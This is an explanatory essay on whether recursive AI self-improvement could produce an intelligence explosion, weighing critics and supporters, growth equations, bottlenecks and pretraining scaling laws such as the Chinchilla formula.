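Some critics reject the idea of a single very intelligent machine before considering returns. In his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that no intelligence is general in the way Good's first step requires, because a mind always works within a body, a culture and a particular set of problems. A human brain achieves little without an upbringing, a language and tools, and most human ability is stored in civilisation rather than in individual brains. If so, the same surroundings would soon limit even a much better brain.

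Yudkowsky replied the same year that chimpanzees and people live in the same world, but only people have gone to the moon. A chimpanzee raised in a human home does not learn physics, so he concluded that the brain must make an enormous difference, even if it needs suitable surroundings. He also argued that intelligence need only be general across the kinds of problem this world contains, not across all conceivable worlds. His reply works well against the claim that better brains are of little use, but it does not show that a machine could learn everything it needs by thinking. Language models start with much of what civilisation has written down, which helps with part of Chollet's problem, but they still need experiments to learn what nobody has written down yet.

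Robin Hanson objected to this argument in a late 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013; "foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff). He asked readers to imagine a company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. Such loops are common, he wrote, since one tool often helps people improve another, but they usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

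Hanson thought the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying recursive self-improvement. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he assembled a team to do that. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Yet its tools never made it radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few great ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds, or a single one, should do any better.

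Yudkowsky's answer was "recursivity", the speed at which what a competitor produces becomes a resource for producing more. He thought it explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. A mouse and a text editor help an engineer work without improving the engineer's brain, whereas a machine that designs a better machine produces a better designer. Hanson replied that he was not sure he understood the term, and that he saw no greater cumulative advantage for AIs than for human teams with tools.

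Engelbart's failure is fairly weak evidence about AI, because people still did all the thinking in his loop. Hanson's point about small insights is stronger. If progress depends on thousands of discoveries in many places, a system has to make or obtain all of them, and being smarter than any one person does not guarantee that it can.

Hanson's objection is mainly to the idea of a single machine racing ahead of everyone else. As Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises his view, he expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies and each one making others possible. That change could still be fast. Yudkowsky cites a 1998 forecast in which Hanson had the world economy doubling in somewhere between a month and a year. A short post at Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that superintelligence would arrive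 gradually and in a decentralised way, but expressed surprise that he found superintelligence plausible at all. Hanson's objection weakens Good's picture of a machine designing its own successor more than it weakens the runaway view, because a loop that runs through an entire economy could still make capability rise at an accelerating rate.

Hanson also told Chalmers that his conclusion was too weak to be interesting, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that Hanson was ignoring how long this would take. IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, or 90 points in 300 years. That might produce people at the level of AI+, but they would not be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. He thought cultural development was perhaps more powerful, but saw little reason to expect it to achieve that much within centuries.

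### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Even if a machine can design a better one, Thorstad gives two reasons why the step may not be able to repeat indefinitely. First, growth often stops at a bottleneck, a single obstacle that holds up everything else. Better hardware requires mines, factories, specialised equipment and a great deal of energy, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Second, physical resources and physical laws set limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times the diameter of an atom, and each new chip plant costs billions of dollars.

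Intelligence has physical limits, and the argument depends on how far they lie above the human level. Yudkowsky points out that nerve cells fire at most about 200 times a second and that their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. The brain also uses about a million times more energy per operation than the theoretical minimum at room temperature. He concludes that a mind could physically think a million times faster than a human, which means it would do a year of human thinking in 31 seconds. Chalmers adds that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop near the highest possible intelligence. These considerations suggest that an intelligence explosion could go far beyond human intelligence before reaching physical limits.

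Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for the runaway view, because they can slow progress immediately. Chalmers is not very worried about them. He expects energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+, and AI+ systems to find new sources. The first expectation is plausible, but finding new sources makes little difference to the pace if a new power station or chip factory still takes years to build.

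### Whether the gains shrink

Chollet, Thorstad and many economists think that the gains will shrink, because that is what usually happens in research. Chollet points out that science already improves itself, since discoveries provide the knowledge and instruments for further discoveries. Yet he estimates that progress has been roughly linear, even though the effort put into it has grown exponentially. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back and the easiest ones are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved by American regulators, and in the 2000s it produced less than one. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

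Yudkowsky accepts much of this evidence but explains it differently. In 2013 he called himself a cynic about scientific progress and suspected that social factors dilute the average contribution about as fast as new researchers join. His main reply, both then and later to Chollet, is again that people could not use their discoveries to improve their own brains. He thinks the historical record therefore reflects progress without the most important part of the loop.

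Thorstad answers that ideas get harder to find because of the field being studied, not because of the researcher's limits. An artificial researcher may remember more and work faster, but it too will make the easy discoveries first. This is a good answer to the claim that machines are exempt from diminishing returns, but it does not settle whether progress slows down, because the number and quality of researchers also matter. If each discovery takes 10% more work than the last but also leads to 20% more research capacity, progress speeds up even though ideas are getting harder to find. The discoveries in the drug and crop examples did not create more researchers, but discoveries in AI research might.

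Researchers disagree about how many human researchers a given amount of computing power is worth. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author answer recent philosophical critics with a model that, by default, has the number of AI researchers growing in proportion to effective compute. A reader objected that a second copy of an AI system is worth less than a second human researcher, who would bring different ideas and training. Davidson's co-author replied that a laboratory that keeps hiring people has to accept less talented ones, whereas every copy of an imaginary researcher, Ava, would be as good as the original and could retrain and specialise. The reader agreed that the first few copies would add a lot, but expected later ones to add less because all the Avas would share the same blind spots. Both are probably partly right, since copies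 are very good for doing many separate tasks but don't readily provide the disagreement that science often depends on.

Chalmers offers one piece of direct evidence that the gains will not shrink. He suggests that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that Turing worked at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so the example cannot show that large gains continue. He also objects that the example mixes up two abilities. Many people of Turing's day may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and his computers could not design anything. The argument requires good designers to make better designers, and the example shows only that a good designer can make something important. Thorstad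 is right about this, so Chalmers's best case for the proportionality thesis is weak.

Thorstad's last argument is that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He adds that the gains described by scaling laws are also less than proportional, while Chalmers's argument requires proportional gains.

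The chess result shows how much such comparisons depend on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means the stronger player's expected score is ten times the weaker player's, and a lead of 800 points means a hundred times. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds against a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct, but neither directly measures how much sooner the next improvement comes, which is what matters for an intelligence explosion. Comparisons at a fixed level of software also leave out better methods, which AI researchers would be working on. Deep Rybka 3 beat Deep Blue's rating by about 500 points with a fifth of the computing power. Human programmers achieved that, so it is evidence that software can improve a great deal, but not that programs can improve themselves.

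Thorstad's objections all rest on a view about the burden of proof. He thinks it is extraordinary to claim that growth will keep accelerating over many orders of magnitude, so supporters of the claim need correspondingly strong evidence. He gives the example of a 1960 model of world population that fitted the past well and projected an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Similarly, rapid growth in AI today would not show that the growth will continue.

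Thorstad's critics reply partly by defending a more modest claim. *Rebooting the Singularity* distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis. It argues that the weak version has better support and faces weaker objections, but is nearly as worrying for AI safety. It also defends the strong version, using data on progress in machine learning. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar middle position. It considers the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety. The modest claim gives up much of what Good claimed. A short burst of self-improvement could be dangerous without leaving human intelligence far behind, and Thorstad's objections are mostly about growth that continues for a very long time.

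### A researcher who thinks ten times faster

Suppose an AI researcher thinks ten times faster than a human colleague but is otherwise no better. It has to run the same experiments, which take as long as before. If a project used to take 100 days, with 50 spent thinking and 50 waiting for results, the thinking now takes 5 days and the waiting still takes 50. The project takes 55 days, so research goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

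This is the arithmetic behind Thorstad's bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process speeds up and the rest does not, the whole can never become more than ten times faster. The result depends heavily on how much of the time goes on waiting:

| Share of the project spent thinking | Overall speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Limit if thinking takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
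| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

Later rounds save less time. Suppose each successor thinks ten times faster than the machine that designed it. If thinking and waiting initially took equal time, the next project takes 50.5 days and the one after that takes 50.05. The first improvement saved 45 days, the second saves 4.5 and the third saves less than half a day. Every machine designs a better one, so Good's fourth step is true, but the gains in research speed shrink, as McDermott said they might.

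Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate things, so he would say that this researcher is faster but not more intelligent. He does think speed alone could achieve a lot. In his reply to his commentators, he imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses did over five years in the Manhattan Project. But the project's staff also had to build enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and faster thinking would not have sped up those plants. Yudkowsky likewise applies his millionfold speed-up only to thinking that does not have to wait for the outside world.

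A more intelligent researcher could also reduce the waiting, perhaps by choosing its experiments so well that it needs half as many. The same project would then take 5 days of thinking and 25 of waiting, which is 3.3 times as fast as the original. It might also learn more from each result, or find a small test that predicts the outcome of a large one. If each new generation could halve the number of experiments again, waiting would no longer be a fixed limit. But the claim that each generation could do this is the proportionality thesis again, applied to judgement in choosing experiments, and nobody can establish it by reasoning about intelligence in general.

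Each round will probably still take some time, because developers have to train and test a new model before they can know that it is better. Liu and colleagues warn that checking improvements may take more resources as the loop continues, and that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner. Once rounds cannot get shorter than 25 days, the pace depends on the gain per round. A constant percentage gain produces exponential growth, while a percentage gain that shrinks quickly enough makes capability level off.

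## Exponential growth, faster growth and a true singularity

Whether a self-improvement loop accelerates depends on how much faster a more capable system improves than a less capable one. Many recent models express this relation in one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is its rate of increase, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, matters most. If p is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. If p is 2, it improves four times as fast, and if p is 0, its capability does not affect how fast it improves.

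The effect of p is easiest to see in the doubling times. Once A has doubled, it has twice as far to go before it doubles again, but it also rises 2^p times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2 ÷ 2^p times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes two years, the later ones are as follows:

| p | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 years | 1,024 years | Linear |
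| 0.5 | 2.8 years | 45 years | Between linear and exponential |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 1.4 years | 32 days | Infinite after 6.8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 34 hours | Infinite after 4 years |

When p is between 0 and 1, growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Ord lists the case p = 0.999, in which A grows roughly as the thousandth power of time. An observer could mistake that for exponential growth for a very long time.

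When p is above 1, the doubling times shrink by a constant factor, so even infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. A becomes infinite on a definite date, which is a mathematical singularity. If A starts at A₀, the date is

t* = A₀^(1−p) ÷ (k(p − 1))

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives the same expression as the latest possible date for any process that improves at least as fast as the equation. The date depends heavily on how far p is above 1. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) sets A₀ and k to 1, which puts the singularity at time 1 when p is 2, time 10 when p is 1.1, and time 100 when p is 1.01. The singularity moves later as p approaches 1 and disappears only when p reaches 1.

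### Solomonoff's loop, smooth and in steps

Ord condenses a model of Solomonoff's into a short example. Suppose computer speed doubles every time researchers have done a fixed amount of thinking, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

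This is the case p = 2. If A is computer speed and starts at 1, then dA/dt = A²/4 and A = 4 ÷ (4 − t), where t is in years. A reaches 2 after 2 years, 4 after 3 years and 8 after 3.5 years, and it becomes infinite at 4 years.

Solomonoff's own equations also include money. He wrote c for the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community as 1. R was the yearly spending on artificial researchers, in units that would buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price. He obtained

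dc/dt = 0.1733(c² − 1)/2 + R

where 0.1733 is the value that makes computing costs halve every four years if only people do the research. Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth again has an exponent of 2. With R = 1, the community becomes infinite after 4.62 years, with R = 0.1 after 11.11 years, and with R = 0.01 after 21.51 years. Cutting the budget to a hundredth delays the date less than fivefold, because computing goes on getting cheaper in the meantime.

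All these dates rely on an assumption that is easy to miss. In a smooth equation, every improvement feeds back immediately, so a gain made in the morning already speeds up the afternoon's work. Suppose instead that improvements take effect only once a year, when a new generation replaces the old one. The rule stays the same, so each year A rises by A²/4:

| Year | Smooth equation | One-year steps |
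|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.31 |
| 4 | Infinite | 3.65 |
| 6 | – | 19.2 |
| 8 | – | about 3,200 |
| 9 | – | about 2.6 million |
| 10 | – | about 1.6 trillion |

At year 4, when the smooth model becomes infinite, the stepwise one has not yet quadrupled. The stepwise model never becomes infinite, because only finitely many steps come before any date and each adds a finite amount. By year 10, however, it is so large that being finite makes little practical difference.

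Smooth equations are often a good approximation to processes that happen in steps. Ord's example is the feedback howl between a microphone and a speaker. When they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, and at shorter distances people usually hear no steps. In AI, many of the steps last months or longer, so the approximation can fail badly.

### Where the exponent comes from

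Economists have a standard way to derive p, based on a law of idea production that goes back to Charles Jones. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that earlier models wrongly predicted faster growth from larger research efforts. In the form that Ord uses, the law is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their individual productivity. The other two parameters describe why extra research effort has diminishing returns.

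The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. Two teams working at the same time will make some of the same discoveries, and they have to coordinate. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size raises technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team's percentage gain halves each time technology doubles. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) puts β at about 3 for the American economy as a whole, if λ is 1, and at about 0.2 for the density of transistors on chips.

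If the number of researchers is fixed, p is 1 − β, so growth is slower than exponential whenever β is above 0. Technology has nevertheless grown at a fairly steady rate because the number of researchers has kept rising. If it rises by n per cent a year, the law leads to steady technological growth of λn/β per cent a year.

Artificial researchers change this. As *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, better AI systems enlarge the workforce that builds the next ones. To put this into the law, let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labour a given amount of compute can supply. If the total compute is C and AI does all the research, then L = CA. Substituting this for L gives

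dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Compute is fixed in this model, so δC^λ is a constant and plays the part of k. The growth exponent is therefore

p = 1 + λ − β

Progress accelerates if λ is above β, meaning the extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of research. Many papers call the ratio λ/β the returns to software research, write it as r, and state the same condition as r above 1. Ord uses r for the exponent p, so his r differs in value from theirs, though the threshold is 1 for both.

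The result depends heavily on the field. If λ is 1, Jones's β for the whole economy would give p = −1, and each doubling would take four times as long as the last. His β for chips would give p = 1.8, and each doubling would take 57% as long as the last. These examples show that the law can describe both a fizzle and an explosion, but they are not estimates for AI software.

The value of λ is also in dispute. Ord takes it to be at most 1, while Jones allows any positive value. In an afterthought to his 1985 essay, Solomonoff argued that a machine with n times the capacity would be far more than n times as productive, because its parts could share everything in full detail, whereas two scientists have to communicate by talking. That would put λ above 1. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 for illustration, which makes p 1.39. With the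 same β and a λ of 0.8, p would be 0.79 and growth would be slower than exponential.

λ may also change as the number of researchers grows. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that a constant λ lets technology advance as fast as anyone likes, given enough researchers. He asks readers to imagine a robot factory. However many of today's engineers join the team, its productivity will not double within ten minutes, because people have to find, build and test improvements, usually over several rounds. AI research has similar limits, since parts of a training run have to wait for earlier parts. More chips allow more runs at once without making any single run shorter.

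Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools for dividing and combining work can raise this ceiling. If it rises at least as fast as the number of artificial researchers, the usual result still holds. If it rises somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may increase the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Almost nobody has measured how quickly the ceiling rises, which is a serious gap because the number of researchers in the models grows far beyond anything in the historical data.

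Holding compute fixed leaves out feedback that could raise the exponent. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds research in other sectors and lets higher economic output fund more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Weak returns in one sector may therefore not prevent explosive growth, although the date of a singularity still depends on the model's assumptions about delays.

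### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Under the equation dA/dt = kA^p, growth is either exponential or slower, or it reaches infinity in finite time. In his August 2026 paper, Ord shows that these are the only two outcomes because the equation uses a power of A. He replaces kA^p with an unspecified function f(A) and asks when A can reach infinity in finite time.

His test is to add up the time that each small gain takes. If A is rising at the rate f(A), then a small gain dA takes a time of dA ÷ f(A). The time to rise from A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these short times:

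t* = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from A₀ to infinity

The model has a singularity at t* if and only if the integral is finite. The function must also stay above zero, or A would stop growing. For Solomonoff's example, f(A) is A²/4 and the integral from 1 is 4, as expected.

Now take dA/dt = A log A. A's proportional growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential and A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral is infinite, so there is no singularity. A reaches every finite level in a finite time, but there is no date by which it has passed them all. Starting from 10, A takes 4.6 units of time to reach a one followed by a hundred zeros, and 13.8 to reach a one followed by a million zeros. This is doubly exponential growth, in which the number of zeros doubles at regular intervals, as in 10, 100, 10,000, 100 million.

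Moravec had come across nearly the same function in 2003, in equations that replaced a more confusing set from 1999. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each addition to world knowledge multiplies computer speed. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's Law. If computers add it at a pace proportional to their speed, then speed follows an equation with p = 2 and becomes infinite. Moravec considered his assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, but a much weaker version still produced a singularity. In the 2003 model, an equation with A(1 + log A) has no singularity, but squaring the logarithm brings it back.

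Kurzweil preferred this kind of growth. In the basic model of *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, knowledge and computing power grow only exponentially. To get faster growth, Kurzweil assumed that the resources people devote to computing also rise exponentially. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, asked why these resources should grow independently of knowledge, when more knowledge would presumably make society richer and so increase them. If they depended on knowledge at all, the model would have a singularity. The objection is a good one, because it shows that Kurzweil avoided infinity by leaving out the effect of knowledge on resources.

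Kurzweil had another argument for A log A. He reasoned that if a network like the internet doubles in size, its value to each user rises but doesn't double, so he took that value to be proportional to the logarithm of the number of users. The total value for n users is then proportional to n log n. Ord applies the same idea to research. If each AI researcher learns a little from the others, so that its output rises with the logarithm of their number, their total output is proportional to A log A. Ord concedes that this leaves only a narrow zone between exponential growth and a singularity, and that duplicated effort or harder problems could easily push a real process out of it. The zone becomes much wider once the model includes the time each round takes.

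### Generation time

Ord's generation time is the time one trip round the self-improvement loop takes. He writes Tₙ for the length of the nth trip and Aₙ for the capability after it. The model has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- Aₙ grows without bound as n increases.

The proof has three cases. If the trip times add up to infinity, only finitely many trips finish before any given date, and finitely many finite gains cannot make A infinite. If A has an upper bound, even infinitely many trips cannot take it past that bound. If the trip times have a finite sum and A has no upper bound, every trip is over by a finite date, and by then A has passed every level.

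The size of the gain per trip has surprisingly little effect on whether a singularity occurs. Suppose that the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies capability A by 2^A, an enormous factor. There is no singularity, because 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no finite total. Now suppose that the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years, only slightly less time, and adds just 1/n to A. This loop reaches a singularity after about 101 years. A singularity therefore depends mainly on the generation time shrinking towards zero quickly enough, and larger gains per trip cannot make up for a generation time that shrinks too slowly.

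Generation time differs from doubling time. In the one-year steps above, A rises more than 600,000-fold between years 9 and 10, equivalent to doubling about every 19 days, but the generation time is still a year. A doubling time that falls towards zero is a sign of super-exponential growth, but not of a singularity.

Real loops almost certainly have a minimum generation time, though self-improvement may shorten all of them substantially. Ord gives a range from decades for replacing the most advanced method of printing chips, to months for better pretraining, to seconds for changes to the software around a model. The shortest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects their gains to run out unless the slower parts improve too.

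Such a floor prevents a singularity, but growth can still be very fast. In the loop whose doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months, A reaches 16 after three years and nine months. If no doubling can take less than three months, A then doubles every three months, or rises 16-fold a year, and passes 500 million by year 10. This is ordinary exponential growth, but few institutions could keep up with it. If the gain per trip also rises, as in the example with one-year steps, growth remains super-exponential even with the floor.

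Li and colleagues reach a similar result with a fixed delay before each improvement begins to help with research. Any delay, however short, prevents the singularity in their models. But if r is above 1, growth is doubly exponential, and the number of zeros in A grows by a factor of r over each period equal in length to the delay.

The 1960 model of world population that Thorstad cites as a warning also had a singularity. According to Li and colleagues, its curve was a hyperbola, the curve that p = 2 produces, and the predicted date of the singularity was Friday, 13 November 2026. Sandberg notes that the curve had stopped fitting by the 1970s. One proposed correction removes the infinity by including a limit on how fast people can reproduce.

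A growth model that wrongly predicts infinity may still be useful before it fails. Sandberg criticises economists who argue that infinite knowledge is impossible and so choose equations that rule out explosive growth. He points out that the equations of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists treat as marking where the theory stops applying. A forecaster should judge a growth model by how well it fits before the singularity. But a good fit may not last, as the population curve fitted for centuries and then stopped fitting.

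### Telling the kinds of growth apart

A singularity depends on the whole future course of the loop, so no measurement over a limited period can establish that one is coming. Suppose that some measure of AI, A, grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Ord shows that if growth rates kept rising like this, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is faster than exponential but finite on every date. Anyone who considered only p would conclude that it was above 1 and mistakenly predict a singularity. Ord still counts a measured p above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but he also wants to know how p is changing and how far the generation time can fall.

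Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic about measurement. They propose that laboratories estimate p from records of power use, data and benchmark scores, then certify growth as safe or act if it crosses a threshold. This could work as an alarm, but it is weaker as a certificate of safety, because a p below 1 today doesn't rule out a higher p once AI takes over more of the research.

Chance makes forecasting harder still. Li and colleagues replace smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times, and more often as capability rises. The condition for an explosion stays the same, but the model gives a range of dates rather than a single date. Even after observing the process until close to the explosion, a forecaster is as uncertain about the time remaining, in proportion to its length, as at the start.

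Li and colleagues also calculate how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see to tell accelerating arrivals from steady ones. This observer sees every improvement and knows in advance the starting rate and the size of the acceleration to look for. If each improvement is 10% and the error rate is 5%, as in their illustration, the observer needs to see about 29 improvements, by which point A has risen roughly 15-fold. Real observers see far less, so they would probably recognise an intelligence explosion only when it was well under way.

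### Physical limits

Physical limits rule out infinite capability, and some also restrict how fast it can grow. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and memory and data connections have limited capacity. Jafari and colleagues use such limits to derive caps on the rate of improvement. If a fixed power supply ultimately limits dA/dt, A can grow at most linearly. If a limit applies to the percentage growth rate, A can grow at most exponentially.

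Most of these limits are far away. Sandberg cites a bound of about 10^43 bits on the information that a one-kilogram object a metre in size could hold. Expansion into space cannot sustain exponential growth forever, because the volume reachable at the speed of light grows only with the cube of time, but nobody is forecasting on the timescale where that matters. Sandberg (2018) found computing speeds still far from their physical limits. Communication and sensing, however, already run at the highest speed physics allows and can improve only in bandwidth, so a faster mind would still have to wait for signals from distant places.

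An intelligence explosion could also end long before it reaches the limits set by physics. Ord lists ceilings set by silicon chips, neural networks, missing training data and weaknesses in the AI that starts the process. He therefore warns against imagining that an explosion would end in perfect rationality. He thinks it quite plausible that growth would first be exponential at the pace of human research, then super-exponential as AI shortens the time between generations, then exponential again at a faster rate once that time reaches its minimum, and would finally level off. Only the second phase resembles the models with a singularity, but capability could rise a great deal during it.

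### What A measures

The equations treat A as a number, but researchers do not agree on what it measures. Even if they could rank all AI systems by intelligence, they would still have to choose a scale. As with Chalmers's proportionality thesis, whether AI progress is super-exponential depends partly on that choice. If A grows doubly exponentially, for example, its logarithm grows only exponentially.

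If a measure goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm does too, only more slowly. Ord concludes that people looking for a singularity need not choose between a measure and its logarithm, although they must when asking whether growth is exponential.

Some other changes of scale do remove the infinity. Suppose a machine makes one mistake in every 10 tasks, later one in 100, then one in 1,000, and finally none. The average number of tasks between mistakes has become infinite, while the success rate has gone from 90% to 100%. Ord compares this to a singularity in physics that disappears when physicists change coordinates. He sees the same problem in a popular measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a person would need to do them. The measure could become infinite if a model never failed at tasks of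 that kind, even if it remained poor at learning new things or at original work.

Conversely, some measures of capability cannot become infinite. Jafari and colleagues propose to measure capability by how close a system's benchmark losses are to the lowest achievable losses. This measure has a maximum, so it stays finite whatever the estimated value of p. They also count it as a singularity if capability reaches a finite level at an infinite rate, but that is quite different from unlimited intelligence.

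In the model based on Jones's law, A is the efficiency of software. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, or run the same ones twice as fast, but none of them becomes more intelligent. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and regards it as roughly a lower bound on what could happen, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. He adds that nobody has yet properly modelled the effect of that work.

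The difference matters because unlimited efficiency may not be enough for human-level ability in every field. Much recent progress has come from training models on tasks with a verifier, and Ord suspects that current methods might plateau on tasks without one. An enormous number of automated researchers could then prove theorems and speed up code at an extraordinary rate, but still be worse than people at work whose quality is hard to judge.

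## Scaling laws and the record of pretraining

The growth equations describe a quantity, A, that has no agreed measure. Pretraining loss is much easier to measure, and since 2020 researchers have had formulas that predict it before a large training run begins. The scaling-law view rests on these formulas. They are weaker evidence for or against the runaway view than people on either side often assume, because they predict what a given method will achieve but not how quickly researchers will find a better one.

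### The formulas of 2020 and 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), most of them at OpenAI, trained language models of many sizes and recorded each one's loss. The loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, meaning that each time one of these was multiplied by a fixed factor, the loss fell by about the same percentage. Each tenfold increase in compute, for example, lowered it by about 11%. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, and some of these lines continued over more than seven powers of ten.

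The formulas were useful mainly for planning. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the central question as how to divide compute between model size and data. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text.

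In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) disagreed, concluding from more than 400 models they trained at DeepMind that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had used roughly the same compute for 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was clearly better despite being a quarter of the size. The research group Epoch AI later gave it 111 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that combines many benchmarks, and gave Gopher 104.

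Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one formula:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- **E** is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- **N** is the number of weights, and A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- **D** is the number of training tokens, and B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited data.
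- **A, B, α and β** are constants that researchers choose to fit the measured losses.

These letters had different meanings in the growth equations, where A was capability and β measured how fast ideas get harder to find.

The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, they give

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The data term is 410.7 ÷ (1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.16. Doubling the data divides this term by 2^0.28, which cuts it by about 18%, to 0.134. Doubling again brings it to 0.111. The first doubling requires another 1.4 trillion tokens and lowers the total loss by only about 1.5%, and the second requires another 2.8 trillion and lowers it by less. For Gopher, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 ≈ 1.99. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's larger size lowers the loss by 0.03, but its smaller dataset raises it by almost 0.09.

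The formula also predicts that if models kept growing but the training data stayed at 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss would keep falling towards 1.85 but never get below it. This limit applies only to one training method and that amount of text.

The split between the terms is less certain than the total loss. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data points from a graph in the 2022 paper and fitted the formula again. They found that the published constants fitted the points poorly and that the stated margins of error were implausibly narrow. Their constants predict almost the same loss for Chinchilla, about 1.97, but E is higher, at 1.82, and the data term is less than half as large and shrinks by about 22% with each doubling of data. The two fits therefore give very different estimates of how much a shortage of text would raise the loss.

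### Moving along the curve and shifting it

The constants are specific to the method used. Hoffmann and colleagues varied the size of their models and the amount of text, but kept the design, the training procedure and the kind of text much the same. Their formula predicts the loss a developer will get by using the same method with more resources, which means moving along the curve. A better method shifts the curve, so the same resources give a lower loss. If a new method reaches the old loss with a third of the compute, it has a compute multiplier of three.

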